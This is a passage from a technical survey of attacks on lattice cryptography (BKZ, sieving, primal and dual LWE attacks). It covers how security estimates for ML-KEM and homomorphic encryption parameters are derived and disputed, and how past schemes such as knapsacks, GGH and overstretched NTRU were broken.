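3. Move the block along by one place. Remove from each vector in the block any part that lies along the basis vectors before it, and solve SVP again.
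4. After reaching the end of the basis, start again from the beginning. Stop when another pass would change little.

In a lattice of dimension d, the first vector of the resulting basis has length about δ^d · V^(1/d). Here V is the lattice's volume, meaning the volume of the cell that its basis vectors span, and δ is the root Hermite factor, which depends only on β. For β above about 50,

δ ≈ ((β/2πe) · (πβ)^(1/β))^(1/(2(β−1))).

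This gives 1.0063 for β = 200 and 1.0040 for β = 400, against about 1.022 for LLL. These factors are raised to the power d, so small differences between them lead to large differences in vector length. In a lattice of dimension 1,000 and volume 1, LLL finds a vector of length about 2.5 billion, while BKZ finds one of length about 525 with β = 200 and 53 with β = 400. The shortest vector of a typical lattice of this kind has length about 8.

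An attacker therefore looks for the smallest β that gives short enough vectors. Most of the attack's computation goes into solving SVP in dimension β, and the amount needed grows exponentially with β.

### Enumeration and sieving

Enumeration solves SVP by a tree search. It writes the unknown short vector as a whole-number combination of the basis vectors and fixes the coefficients one at a time, starting with the last. The length bound leaves only a few possible values for each coefficient, and pruning discards branches that are unlikely to succeed. Enumeration needs little memory, but its running time is 2 to a power proportional to β log β. Sieving takes time 2 to a power proportional to β, so it is faster once β is large enough. A 2019 sieving implementation was faster than enumeration from about dimension 70.

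A sieve begins with a huge list of lattice vectors of roughly equal length. If two of them are less than 60 degrees apart, their difference is shorter than either. *An Improved Quantum Algorithm for 3-Tuple Lattice Sieving* (Engelberts, Chen and colleagues, 2025) puts the probability that a random pair in dimension β produces a shorter vector at about 2^(−0.2075β). A list of about 2^(0.2075β) vectors, or about 2^83 for β = 400, therefore contains enough such pairs to make a new list of the same size. The sieve repeats this process, and after a modest number of rounds the vectors are close to the shortest possible.

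Most of the time goes into finding the good pairs. If every vector is compared with every other, the number of comparisons grows as the square of the list size, or 2^(0.415β). Later algorithms scatter many reference points over the sphere and group each vector with the points nearest to it. They then compare only vectors that share a point, since these are more likely to be within 60 degrees of each other.

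| Year | Computer | Exponent (per dimension) | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | classical | 0.415 | compare all pairs |
| 2011 | classical | 0.384 | two levels of regions on the sphere |
| 2013 | classical | 0.378 | three levels |
| 2015 | classical | 0.337, then 0.298 | hashing of nearby vectors |
| 2016 | classical | 0.292 | filing under structured reference points |
| 2016 | quantum | 0.265 | the same, with Grover's quantum search |
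| 2021 | quantum | 0.2570 | quantum walks |
| 2023 | quantum | 0.2563 | reusable quantum walks |

The July 2026 version of the paper by Engelberts and colleagues still gives 0.2925 and 0.2563 as the best exponents. It introduces a quantum sieve that combines three vectors at a time, which lowers the memory exponent from 0.2075 to 0.1887. The new sieve's time exponent is 0.2846, down from 0.3098 for earlier quantum sieves of this type. It helps an attacker who is short of memory but is slower than the fastest quantum sieve.

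Elena Kirshanova and Thijs Laarhoven proved in 2021 that the classical exponent cannot fall below 0.292 for a broad class of sieves, which look for close pairs by sorting vectors into regions of the sphere. The proof assumes that the vectors point in random directions. It doesn't cover algorithms that find close pairs by other means, exploit hidden relations among the vectors, or avoid sieving altogether. The same paper gave a corresponding limit of 0.265 for quantum sieves that use Grover's search. André Chailloux and Johanna Loyer reached 0.257 the same year by using quantum walks, which that limit doesn't cover. A classical algorithm could get around the 0.292 limit in the same way, although nobody has found one that does.

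The exponents in the table are heuristic. They assume that the vectors in each new list are as random as those in the first, which experiments support but do not prove. *Smooth Sailing through Spherical Shells* (Doulgerakis and Laarhoven, 2026) proved the 0.292 exponent for random lattices without this assumption. Its sieve discards some vectors at each step so that those remaining are independent and uniformly distributed. *Gaussian Difference Dynamics* (Gao, Han and Hu, 2026) proved an exponent of 0.4130 for all lattices. The best proven exponent for all lattices had been 1 for more than a decade before a series of papers in 2026 lowered it.

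These proofs make it less likely that sieving will turn out slower than expected in large dimensions. They don't lower the estimated running time of attacks, because designers already used the heuristic figure when choosing parameters. An LWE lattice isn't random in the sense of the theorem, because it contains an unusually short vector, but cryptanalysts expect most of the blocks that BKZ works on to behave like random lattices.

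### The primal attack

The primal attack looks for a single short vector that contains both the secret and the errors. Given m equations b = As + e, the whole-number vectors (x, y, t) for which Ax + y = tb modulo q form a lattice of dimension d = n + m + 1 and volume q^m. This lattice contains (s, e, 1), which is very short if the secret is as small as the errors.

A sieve on the whole lattice would find this vector, but BKZ can do so with much smaller blocks. In BKZ's final block, only the part of (s, e, 1) perpendicular to the earlier basis vectors remains. If the entries have typical size σ, that part has length about σ√β. The attack succeeds when this is no longer than the vector BKZ would otherwise expect to find there:

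σ√β ≤ δ^(2β−d−1) · q^(m/d).

The SVP solver then returns the projection of the hidden vector, and the attacker can recover the rest cheaply.

Kyber-512, the submission that became the smallest version of ML-KEM, has n = 512, q = 3,329 and σ ≈ 1.22 for both the secret and the errors. With m = 486 equations, d is 999. At β = 400 the left side is 24.5 and the right side is 23.4, so the attack fails. At β = 406 both sides are about 24.7 and it succeeds. The hidden vector is about ten times shorter than the shortest vector expected in a typical lattice of this size. Gao and colleagues prove that a sieve finds such an isolated vector in time 2^(0.2925d) on any lattice, which is 2^292 for d = 999. With the same exponent, a sieve in dimension 406 takes about 2^119 steps.

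Under this condition, a larger modulus-to-noise ratio allows a smaller block size β. In this example, doubling q without changing the errors multiplies the right side by about 1.4.

### The dual attack

The dual attack tests whether b is random. It looks for short vectors w and v such that Aᵀw = v modulo q, where Aᵀ is A with rows and columns exchanged. For a real LWE instance,

w·b = v·s + w·e mod q,

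which tends to be small because every vector on the right is short. If b is random, w·b is equally likely to take any value modulo q.

One such product gives very little information. Guo and Johansson give the advantage of a single test as exp(−2π²τ²), where τ is the length of the short vector times the error size, divided by q. The number of vectors needed is roughly one over the square of this advantage, which is about 19,000 for τ = 1/2 and about 2^57 for τ = 1. A larger block size gives shorter vectors, so fewer are needed, but each sieve takes more computation. One run of a sieve produces many short vectors.

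To recover the secret, the attacker guesses some of its entries and subtracts their contribution from b. This leaves a smaller LWE instance if the guess is correct and a vector that looks random if it is wrong. The attacker scores each guess by adding up the results from all the short vectors, using a fast Fourier transform (FFT) to compute the scores of many guesses at once.

### Guessing zeros in a sparse secret

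Some FHE schemes use sparse secrets, in which most entries are zero, because these reduce the noise that bootstrapping adds. A hybrid attack exploits this sparsity by combining guesses about the secret with lattice reduction. The attacker guesses that certain entries are zero and drops the corresponding columns of A, which makes the lattice problem smaller.

Suppose a secret has 32,768 entries, of which 64 are nonzero. The attacker picks 4,096 positions and assumes that they are all zero. The chance of being right is about (7/8)^64, or one in 5,100. The attacker can reduce the dimension by an eighth this way, but needs about 5,100 attempts, each with a different choice of positions. Removing half the entries would take about 2^64 attempts, so the best number of positions to guess balances the number of attempts against the computation each one requires.

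If each entry of the secret were −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, a guess that 100 particular entries are all zero would be right with probability 3^(−100). Attackers can also allow for a few nonzero entries among the guessed positions. A meet-in-the-middle search then splits the guess into two halves and matches them through a stored table, which reduces the search time to roughly its square root but uses more memory. Hybrid methods can use either the primal or the dual attack for the remaining lattice problem, and for sparse secrets they are sometimes the best attack known.

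### The dispute over dual attacks

Before 2021, most designers considered the dual attack weaker than the primal attack. Guo and Johansson then combined a two-step reduction strategy with a Fourier transform that needs less computation and guesses some entries only modulo 2. The reduction strategy first reduces the basis with BKZ and then runs one larger sieve to collect short vectors. Guo and Johansson estimated that their attack brought Kyber-768 below the security level NIST required. They also found that a parameter set in a draft standard for homomorphic encryption, meant to provide 192 bits of security, could be broken in 2^187 operations.

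In April 2022, MATZOV, an encryption and information security unit of the Israeli army, released *Report on the Security of LWE*, which claimed larger gains. Its method rounds the equations to a smaller modulus before applying the FFT. This lets the attacker remove more secret entries from the lattice, and for Kyber-1024 it lowers the lattice dimension by up to 80 compared with Guo and Johansson's attack. MATZOV estimated the security of Kyber-512 at 137.5 bits, 14 bits below its designers' estimate. About 6 of those 14 bits came from a more efficient way to organise the sieve, which also helps the primal attack.

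These estimates count each access to a huge memory as one simple operation. In the mailing-list discussion of MATZOV's *Improved Dual Lattice Attack* (2022), Daniel Apon of the MITRE Corporation calculated that storing 2^90 lattice vectors on older chips laid flat would cover a square about 42% as wide as the Earth, even at one bit per vector. Daniel J. Bernstein replied that chips had since become much denser and that the attack might need far fewer vectors. He also doubted that accounting for memory would restore the lost security, because the older estimates already included a large burden for local computation, and the two burdens could not simply be added together.

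Léo Ducas and Ludo Pulles raised a more basic problem in 2023. The analyses of both new attacks assumed that different short vectors contribute independently to a guess's score, which would make a high score for a wrong guess extremely rare. But each wrong guess produces a roughly random point in space. With enough guesses, some of these points lie closer to the lattice than the point for the correct guess, so the score cannot single out the correct one. Some of the claimed attacks used that many guesses, so their estimates of the computation needed could not be right. The journal paper by Ducas and Pulles (2026), *Accurate Score Prediction for Dual-Sieve Attacks*, also replaces the faulty assumption. Its predicted scores match experiments well, so researchers can estimate how often an attack accepts a wrong guess or misses the correct one.

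Other researchers tried to prove that some form of dual attack works. In 2024 Pouly and Shen proved this for one version without any statistical assumptions, and Qu and Xu (2025), in *On the Provable Dual Attack for LWE by Modulus Switching*, added rounding to a smaller modulus. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LaMS*, announced a more efficient version, but after correcting an error in its success probability, they found it less efficient than Pouly and Shen's. These proofs do not show that the attacks are competitive with the best heuristic ones.

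The most important repair is *Assessing the Impact of a Variant of MATZOV's Dual Attack on Kyber* (CRYPTO 2025), by Carrier, Meyer-Hilfiger and colleagues. It replaces MATZOV's rounding with a method from the theory of error-correcting codes. It also assumes that some secret entries are zero, instead of trying all their values, and repeats the attack with different choices of entries. The analysis avoids the independence assumption and has experimental support, yet its estimates of the computation required are close to MATZOV's.

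| Estimate, in bits | Kyber-512 | Kyber-768 | Kyber-1024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST's requirement | 143 | 207 | 272 |
| Designers' estimate | 151 | 215 | 287 |
| Guo and Johansson | 147 | 205 | 272 |
| MATZOV | 137.5 | 193.5 | 257.8 |
| Carrier and colleagues | 139.5 | 195.1 | 259.7 |

Ducas replied within hours of the announcement, in the thread started by Carrier (2025), *Selected Algorithm 2022 OFFICIAL COMMENT*. He wrote that the new estimate underestimated the work of lattice reduction by 2.5 bits and left out about 5 bits of sieving overhead for Kyber-512. Adding both would raise the estimate to about 147 bits, above NIST's requirement. He also questioned whether 32-bit arithmetic was precise enough for an FFT on more than 2^100 numbers. The sieving overhead affects primal attacks too, so he judged the two attacks "neck-to-neck" and agreed that designers should not dismiss the dual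 attack.

The repaired dual attack lowers security estimates by roughly ten bits or more, depending on the key size and which overheads are counted, without improving the sieving exponent. Doulgerakis and Laarhoven have since proved, for random lattices, another assumption that dual attacks rely on, namely that the sieve returns every lattice vector up to about 1.15 times the expected shortest length. No one has yet proved how the scores of different guesses are correlated. *What Happens When integrating Modulus Switching and Lossy Source Coding* (Li and Zheng, 2026) describes a further variant whose savings matter mostly to attackers who have little memory or many targets.

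### Challenge records and the pace of progress

The Technical University of Darmstadt has run a public SVP challenge since 2010. In March 2025, a team led by Jintai Ding solved it in dimension 200, the largest the website accepts, according to the team's university (XJTLU, 2025). Ding said the record had been about 130 a decade earlier, and that ten more dimensions make the problem roughly ten times harder. He expects current standards to become vulnerable at dimension 400, which by that rule is about 10^20 times harder than dimension 200.

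A companion challenge tests LWE directly. By 2024 cryptanalysts had solved instances with n = 90 and errors of 0.5% of the modulus, and with n = 40 and errors of 3.5%. These instances are far smaller than those used in encryption schemes. *Benchmarking Attacks on Learning with Errors* (2024) also points out that the Darmstadt challenges include no small secrets, no small errors and no Ring-LWE, all of which are common in FHE. The records are therefore a good check on how much computation sieving takes, but of little use for judging attacks that exploit sparse secrets.

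Much of the progress in the SVP records came from better implementations and hardware rather than better exponents. In 2018 a sieve solved dimension 151 in about 460 core-days, while the previous record, for dimension 150, had taken about 180,000. Bernstein (2018) objected that the older computation had given up a factor of about a hundred in speed to run on many machines in parallel. If so, the like-for-like speedup was closer to a factor of 4 than 400. In 2021 Ducas, Stevens and van Woerden raised the record from 155 to 180 in 51.6 days on a single server with four graphics processors and 1.5 terabytes of memory. Both advances used sieving methods whose exponents were already known.

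At block size β = 400, the fall in the classical exponent from 0.415 to 0.2925 between 2008 and 2016 removed 49 bits of security. Since then the classical exponent has not changed, and the fall in the quantum exponent has removed only about 4 more. This remained true in 2026, when progress on provable sieving was faster than ever. AI tools helped with some of that progress. Gao and colleagues used OpenAI's Codex in designing their algorithm, and Doulgerakis and Laarhoven used ChatGPT to develop the nearest-neighbour part of their proof, but neither paper achieved an exponent below 0.292.

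Researchers have kept finding savings in lower-order terms. In 2018 Ducas showed that a sieve in a smaller dimension can usually find the shortest vector of the full block, because it produces many short vectors and one of them normally extends to the answer. By his asymptotic formula, this saves about 37 dimensions, or 11 bits, at β = 400. MATZOV's sieve, which needs less computation, removed about 6 more bits, and Ducas's later count of hidden overheads added about 5 back. In the 2022 discussion, Bernstein complained that people had repeatedly dismissed such speedups as smaller than the uncertainty in the estimates, even though together they came to far more than 30 bits.

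A lower exponent would weaken large parameters more than small ones. Reducing it by 0.01 would remove 4 bits at β = 400 and 8 bits at β = 800. Ducas's dimension saving grows more slowly, from 11 bits to about 17 over the same range, and a more efficient inner step in the sieve removes roughly the same number of bits at any size. Designers can therefore offset most lower-order savings with a modest increase in dimension.

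## How security margins are estimated

Designers estimate how many operations each known attack on LWE would take, then choose parameters that make the smallest estimate large enough. The base-2 logarithm of that estimate is the scheme's security level in bits. *On the concrete hardness of Learning with Errors* (Albrecht, Player and Scott, 2015) surveyed the attacks and introduced a program for this calculation. Most designers of FHE schemes now use its successor, the Lattice Estimator.

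### What the estimator computes

The user enters the dimension n, the modulus q, the distributions of the secret and the errors, and the number of equations available. The program treats every instance as plain LWE, so for a Module-LWE scheme, n is the ring degree times the module rank. Kyber-512, for example, has n = 512.

For the primal attack, the Lattice Estimator's *Source code for estimator.lwe_primal* shows the following search:

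1. Pick a block size β and compute the root Hermite factor δ that BKZ reaches with it.
2. Find the smallest lattice dimension d at which the hidden vector would emerge. If there is none, this β fails.
3. Use a cost model, which is a formula for the number of operations BKZ needs, given β and d.
4. Try other block sizes and keep the cheapest that works.

The program runs similar searches for the dual, hybrid, BKW and algebraic attacks. For Kyber-512 it gives 178.8 bits for BKW, 149.9 for a basic dual attack, 143.8 for the primal attack, 140.2 for a primal variant that ends with one larger SVP computation, and 139.7 for a dual attack that guesses part of the secret. The lowest of these figures is the security estimate. The program's quick mode gives 118.6 bits for the same primal attack with the same block size of 406, and the 25-bit difference from 143.8 comes entirely from the cost model.

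The program omits some published attacks, including several hybrid methods that exploit sparse secrets, but it still gives some idea of how much sparsity matters. One example in the source code changes Kyber-512 so that only 32 of the 512 secret entries are nonzero, and the program then estimates a meet-in-the-middle hybrid attack at 73.4 bits.

### From ring degree 32,768 to 128 bits

In 2018 HomomorphicEncryption.org, a standards group of researchers and companies, adopted a set of parameter tables. According to the group's *Security Guidelines* page, FHE libraries have used them widely. For 128 bits of security at ring degree 32,768, the tables allow a modulus of up to 881 bits. The secret's entries are −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the errors have standard deviation 3.19. The estimate for the primal attack goes like this:

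1. The secret's entries have a typical size of 0.82, against 3.19 for the errors. The attacker multiplies the secret's coordinates by 3.9 so that every entry of the hidden vector has about the same size. This also increases the lattice's volume V by a factor of 3.9^32,768, which makes the attack slightly easier.
2. The best number of equations is about 32,780, so the lattice has dimension d ≈ 65,550. A single Ring-LWE sample provides 32,768 equations, which is close enough.
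3. The attack succeeds when σ√β ≤ δ^(2β−d−1) · V^(1/d), where σ is now 3.19. At β = 317 the left side is 57 and the right side is 44, so the attack fails. At β = 318 the right side rises to 85 and it succeeds.
4. The 2018 cost model charges 0.292β + 16.4 bits for each SVP computation and assumes 8d of them. The total is 92.9 + 16.4 + 19.0 = 128.3 bits.

The standard lists 128.5 bits for this attack, which corresponds to a block size of 319, and also 128.5 for the dual attack.

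Only the first of the three terms in step 4 comes from the sieving exponent. The other two add 35 bits of overhead, and the evidence for them is thin. The 16.4 comes from experiments in small dimensions, where the best fit was 0.387β + 16.4. The Lattice Estimator keeps that constant but replaces the slope with the theoretical 0.292, which is described in a code comment as simply a choice. The 19.0 assumes that BKZ makes eight passes over the basis and solves a separate SVP instance at every position. The 2018 standard calls it plausible that an attacker could share work between these instances, which would remove some of the 19 bits.

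### The same attack under other cost models

Albrecht, Curtis and colleagues (2018) applied every cost model proposed in NIST's competition to every LWE-based scheme submitted, to see how much the choice of model mattered. The table below makes the same comparison for two parameter sets, using the formulas in the current estimator. The block sizes are fixed at 318 for the FHE set and 406 for Kyber-512, so only the estimated work of lattice reduction changes.

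| Cost model | FHE set, 881-bit modulus | Kyber-512 |
|---|---|---|
| Core-SVP, quantum | 84.3 | 107.6 |
| Core-SVP, classical | 92.9 | 118.6 |
| MATZOV's gate count (the estimator's default) | 126.2 | 143.8 |
| 2018 FHE standard | 128.3 | 147.9 |
| Kyber designers' gate count | 132.6 | 150.4 |
| Enumeration, 2021 formula | 173.3 | 219.0 |
| Enumeration, 2012 formula | 212.7 | 280.8 |

Core-SVP counts a single sieve in dimension β and ignores overhead. The gate counts multiply the estimated number of logic gates in a sieve by the number of SVP computations. They also include Ducas's trick of sieving in a smaller dimension, here 287 instead of 318. Neither approach accounts for memory. The enumeration models describe an attacker who needs almost no memory.

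The highest estimate for the FHE set is 128 bits above the lowest. This gap overstates the real uncertainty, because an attacker with enough memory would choose sieving over enumeration. In a talk, Player (2018) called the block size at which sieving becomes faster a "pressing open problem". In the following year's sieving implementation, the crossover was near dimension 70, far below 318.

The classical sieving models alone still differ by 40 bits. A machine that performs 10^20 operations a second, or about 2^91 a year, would need about three years for the core-SVP count and about 31 billion years for MATZOV's. Relative to one year of that machine's work, the margin is only two bits under core-SVP and 35 bits under MATZOV's model.

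Memory is one reason to expect the true figure to be higher. The NTRU Prime team, who designed another lattice encryption scheme, compute 16 estimates for each parameter set. These cover every combination of four choices: classical or quantum attackers, memory use ignored or realistically counted, hybrid attacks included or not, and sieving or enumeration. Sieving generally gives the lower estimate, but enumeration does when the attacker is quantum and memory use is counted. An estimate that counts memory use but leaves out enumeration can therefore make a scheme look too strong.

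### The 2024 revision

The 881-bit modulus for ring degree 32,768 no longer meets the 128-bit security target. *Security Guidelines for Implementing Homomorphic Encryption*, published by Bossuat, Cammarota and colleagues in December 2024, gives new tables based on MATZOV's cost model. Under that model, the 881-bit set has an estimated 126.2 bits of security against the primal attack. The new tables lower the limit to 868 bits, which raises the β the attacker needs from 318 to 325 and the estimated security to 128.1 bits.

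| Ring degree | 128 bits (2018) | 128 bits (2024) | 192 bits (2024) | 256 bits (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 27 | 26 | – | – |
| 4,096 | 109 | 106 | 73 | 56 |
| 16,384 | 438 | 430 | 297 | 230 |
| 32,768 | 881 | 868 | 597 | 462 |
| 65,536 | – | 1,747 | 1,199 | 929 |
| 131,072 | – | 3,523 | 2,411 | 1,866 |

The entries are the largest permitted modulus, in bits, for a secret with entries −1, 0 and 1.

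The 2018 standard had separate tables for quantum attackers, and at degree 32,768 its main quantum model allowed an 827-bit modulus. Bossuat and colleagues removed such tables after feedback on a draft. They cited work suggesting that quantum sieving is only slightly better than classical sieving, even under optimistic assumptions about quantum memory and error correction. Readers can still run quantum estimates with their published scripts.

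Many implementations of bootstrapping use sparse secrets, which neither set of tables covers. The 2024 guidelines omit them because the estimator lacks some of the relevant attacks. HomomorphicEncryption.org lists a repository on sparse secrets as a current project, but it lists no revision of the tables since 2024. An operator who builds a box from a library with sparse bootstrapping keys therefore can't look up the box's security level in either document.

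The guidelines also treat Ring-LWE as plain LWE because nobody knew how to exploit the ring structure. They predate Anthropic's quantum algorithm, which one independent reviewer quoted in NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026) called a surprise "as a theoretical matter". The algorithm does not change the numbers in the table, but it weakens the case for extrapolating them to much larger rings.

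### Why the ring degree grows with the modulus

The modulus has to leave room for the noise that each multiplication adds. Bossuat and colleagues give a BFV example, generated with the OpenFHE library, that uses a 360-bit ciphertext modulus to support ten successive multiplications, or 36 bits per multiplication. The evaluation keys need another 60 bits, which also count towards security because an attacker can target the keys instead of the ciphertexts. The total of 420 bits just fits under the limit for degree 16,384. At 36 bits per multiplication, degree 32,768 allows roughly 20 multiplications before bootstrapping is needed.

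The table shows that doubling the ring degree allows about twice as many bits of modulus. This follows from the success condition. When q is very large, the best choice of d reduces the condition to approximately

log δ = log q / (4n).

For the worked example this gives δ = 1.00467, and BKZ with β = 318 achieves 1.00466. The ratio of log q to n therefore almost entirely determines the block size. Doubling the number of bits in q while keeping n the same also doubles log δ, so much weaker lattice reduction is enough. One test case in the estimator's code has a 64-bit modulus in dimension 1,030, with binary secrets and errors of size 3.19. The attack on it needs a block size of only 78 and takes about 2^53.1 operations. At nearly the same dimension, the 2024 table allows a 26-bit modulus.

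More precisely, security depends on the modulus-to-noise ratio. The guidelines show this in their table for TFHE-type schemes, where designers fix the modulus and increase the errors instead. In dimension 630, with secret entries of −1, 0 and 1, a 32-bit modulus requires errors of size 2^17.2 and a 64-bit modulus requires 2^49.2. The ratio is 2^14.8 in both cases. *Guidance for Efficient Selection of Secure Parameters for Fully Homomorphic Encryption* (2024) gives formulas for choosing secure parameters without lookup tables.

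A higher security level either reduces the amount of computation possible between bootstraps or requires a larger ring. In the 2018 standard, using core-SVP instead of the less cautious model cuts the modulus at degree 32,768 from 881 bits to 706. At 36 bits per multiplication, that allows nearly five fewer multiplications. Keeping all 881 bits would require a degree of about 41,000, which in practice means 65,536 because the degree is normally a power of two.

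### How ML-KEM differs

ML-KEM only has to encrypt a short key and decrypt it once, so its noise barely grows. Decryption almost never fails even with a 12-bit modulus of 3,329. PQShield's (2026) technical evaluation of the standard gives failure probabilities between 2^−139 and 2^−174. The modulus-to-noise ratio of ML-KEM's smallest version is about 2^11, compared with 2^879 for the worked FHE example. Because the ratio is so much smaller, a dimension of 512 is enough to make the attacker use a block size of 406, while the FHE set can be attacked with a block size of 318 despite having 64 times the dimension.

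The two fields also use different thresholds. For the lowest level of ML-KEM, NIST requires 2^143 gates, its estimate for finding a 128-bit AES key by exhaustive search. The 2024 FHE guidelines also define their lowest level by comparison with the same search, but in practice any parameter set qualifies if the estimator reports more than 2^128 operations. The default model counts gates in both cases, although the documentation describes its unit as roughly one processor cycle. By NIST's measure, an FHE set labelled "128-bit" is about 15 bits short of the lowest level.

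ML-KEM does not clearly meet that measure. PQShield concluded that all versions of ML-KEM reach their target levels under core-SVP and MATZOV's model, but the estimator's default settings give 139.7 bits for the best attack on Kyber-512, which is below 143. The scheme presumably meets its target only if one also counts resources that these models leave out, such as memory.

### What "128 bits" means

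An estimate of 128 bits means that the fastest attack the program covers would take about 2^128 operations, if the heuristics behind the calculation are right. The estimate leaves out attacks that nobody has invented, so it is not a lower bound on the work needed to break the scheme. Discovering a better attack can only lower the estimate, but analyzing an existing attack more accurately can raise or lower it.

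Security estimates have changed several times. Changing the FHE cost model between 2018 and 2024 lowered the estimate for the 881-bit parameter set by only about 2 bits, whereas the dual attacks lowered the estimates for a draft FHE parameter set by 5 bits and for Kyber-512 by up to 14 bits.

The worked example's revised figure of 126.2 bits comes from the primal attack combined with MATZOV's more efficient sieve, so it does not depend on the disputed part of MATZOV's report. That part is the dual attack, which Ducas and Pulles challenged in *Does the Dual-Sieve Attack on Learning with Errors even Work?* Bossuat and colleagues note that researchers generally accept the sieve, but acknowledge that nobody knows exactly which parameters the objections to the dual attack apply to.

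De Perthuis and Trenkić (2025) found that the existing fine-grained estimators for the primal attack disagree with experimental data. These estimators implicitly assume that the hidden vector's length changes several times during the attack, although it is fixed from the start. They also use only the mean and variance of the secret and the errors, so they give the same estimate for different distributions that share both.

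Estimates can also change between software versions, according to the estimator's documentation, which advises users to record the exact version. If parameters are chosen so that their estimated security is only a fraction of a bit above the threshold, as in FHE tables, an update could put the estimate below it.

### Are the estimates conservative?

The 2018 standard calls both of its cost models "very conservative" because they ignore memory and assume lattice reduction runs faster than it does in any implementation. This description is fair for core-SVP. That model counts only one SVP computation, although BKZ makes hundreds of thousands, and it treats each of the sieve's exponentially many steps as a single operation with no overhead.

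The description fits the 128.3-bit estimate less well, because that model includes 35 bits of overhead, which better algorithms can reduce without improving the sieving exponent, as MATZOV's more efficient sieve did. FHE is also more exposed than ML-KEM to such improvements, since the number of SVP computations grows with the lattice dimension. Under the 2018 model, these repeated computations add 19 bits for the FHE set and 13 for Kyber-512. If an attacker could reduce a basis of dimension 65,550 with little more computation than a single SVP computation takes, the FHE estimate would fall further.

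Objections based on the physical size of an attacker's memory are also much weaker for FHE sets at the 128-bit level than for ML-KEM. Attacking the FHE set takes a sieve in dimension 287, which stores about 2^59.5 vectors, or roughly 230 exabytes at one byte per coordinate. That memory would be enormous, but not the size of a continent. The same calculation for Kyber-512 gives about 40 million exabytes.

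No one has tested the models at the block sizes that matter. By Ding's rule of thumb, a single SVP computation in dimension 318 would be nearly a trillion times harder than the record in dimension 200, and the attack needs hundreds of thousands of them. *Benchmarking Attacks on Learning with Errors* lists about a decade of practical experiments, and the primal attacks among them use dimensions of at most 200. The paper's own primal attacks recovered no secrets after more than 1,100 hours, even though the secrets were unusually sparse.

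Such failures are consistent with high security estimates, but they don't show whether the security level is 120 bits or 140. The same experiments also revealed errors in the analysis of a hybrid dual attack. A published formula underestimated how many times the attacker must repeat the basic version, which makes that version look easier than it is. Earlier work on the meet-in-the-middle version overestimated how many short vectors the attacker needs, so it made the attack look too hard.

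## Lattice schemes that were broken, and why

Cryptographers estimate the security of a lattice scheme by assuming that an attacker will apply some form of lattice reduction to the problem the designer had in mind. Most broken lattice schemes failed because someone either bypassed that problem or found a much easier version of it.

### Knapsacks and GGH encryption

Ralph Merkle and Martin Hellman's knapsack scheme of 1978 was one of the first public-key encryption schemes. Lattice methods broke it, although the scheme itself doesn't use lattices. The public key is a list of numbers, and the sender encrypts a string of bits by adding up the numbers in the positions where the bit is 1. Finding which numbers add up to a given total is NP-complete in general, but easy if each number exceeds the sum of all the smaller ones, as in (2, 3, 7, 14).

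The key holder disguises an easy list, (2, 3, 7, 14), by multiplying each entry by 12 modulo 31, which gives the public list (24, 5, 22, 13). The bits 1, 0, 1, 1 are then encrypted as 24 + 22 + 13 = 59. To decrypt, the key holder multiplies 59 by 13, the inverse of 12 modulo 31, and reduces the result modulo 31 to get 23. The only entries in the easy list that add up to 23 are 2, 7 and 14.

The disguise leaves a pattern in the public numbers, each of which is the denominator of a fraction close to 13/31. For 24 the fraction is 10/24, since 24·13 = 10·31 + 2, and for the others the fractions are 2/5, 9/22 and 5/13. The attacker doesn't know the numerators, but at realistic sizes the closeness of the fractions nearly determines them, as Odlyzko explains in *The Rise and Fall of Knapsack Cryptosystems*. With 100 numbers in the list, the fractions for the smallest secret numbers agree to within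 about 2^−300. In the spring of 1982, Adi Shamir announced a polynomial-time method for finding the numerators, and Ernest Brickell later broke a version that repeated the disguise several times.

Lagarias and Odlyzko ignored the disguise and built a lattice in which the correct choice of numbers is a short vector, which they found with LLL. Their attack works on most lists whose numbers are large enough, however the designer produced them. NP-completeness gave no protection, because it concerns the hardest lists and the key generator produces only special ones.

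In 1997 Goldreich, Goldwasser and Halevi proposed GGH, a scheme that uses lattices directly. The secret key is a basis of short, nearly perpendicular vectors, and the public key B is a bad basis of the same lattice. The sender turns a message m into the lattice point mB and adds an error vector in which each entry is 3 or −3. The designers conjectured that GGH was safe in practice from about dimension 300, and they posted five challenges in dimensions 200 to 400.

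Nguyen (1999), in *Cryptanalysis of the Goldreich-Goldwasser-Halevi Cryptosystem from Crypto '97*, noticed that adding 3 to every coordinate of the ciphertext turns each error of ±3 into 6 or 0, and both vanish modulo 6. This leaves exact linear equations for the message m modulo 6, which have at most 12 solutions for about 98% of public keys. Subtracting the known part of the message and dividing by 6 gives a closest vector problem in the same lattice with errors of ±1/2, six times smaller than before. Nguyen then used standard lattice reduction to solve the challenges in dimensions 200, 250, 300 and 350. He also recovered an eighth of the plaintext in dimension 400, and one of the scheme's designers called it "dead".

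### NTRU with a large modulus

NTRU, from 1996, is another encryption scheme based on polynomials. Its public key is h = g/f modulo q, where f and g are secret polynomials with small coefficients. Several FHE proposals of 2012 and 2013 used NTRU keys, partly because an NTRU ciphertext is one polynomial instead of two. These proposals needed a very large q to leave room for noise.

The pair (f, g) is a short vector in a lattice of dimension 2n that anyone can construct from h. Multiplying both f and g by a power of X gives another short vector in the same lattice. The lattice therefore contains n independent short vectors, which span an unusually dense sublattice. Raising q spreads out the rest of the lattice but does not change these vectors. The usual lattice for plain LWE contains only one such vector (and its negative).

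*A subfield lattice attack on overstretched NTRU assumptions* (Albrecht, Bai and Ducas, 2016) exploited this by mapping h to a smaller ring. The image of (f, g) there has larger coefficients, but they are still small relative to q when q is huge, and the lattice has a lower dimension. A good enough solution in the smaller ring leads back to a short vector in the original lattice. A year later, Kirchner and Fouque showed that the smaller ring was unnecessary, because ordinary lattice reduction on the full lattice finds the dense sublattice. Changing to a ring without suitable subrings therefore doesn't repair the schemes. According to *Characterizing overstretched NTRU attacks* (De Micheli, Heninger and Shani, 2020), attacks of this type broke suggested parameters for several schemes.

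Before 2016, cryptanalysts expected lattice reduction to perform about equally well on NTRU and Ring-LWE. In *NTRU Fatigue*, Ducas and van Woerden (2021) found that it performs better on NTRU once the modulus q exceeds about 0.004·n^2.484, where n is the ring degree. For n = 509, this threshold is about 21,000, and the smallest NTRU parameter set in NIST's competition was below it, with a modulus of 2,048. For n = 32,768, the threshold is about 2^29, but FHE at that degree uses moduli of several hundred bits.

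Stehlé and Steinfeld had proved in 2011 that h is almost perfectly random if the coefficients of f and g have size around √q. The practical FHE parameters lacked this guarantee. They used far smaller coefficients, because large ones leave little room for noise.

### Errors too small and rings too convenient

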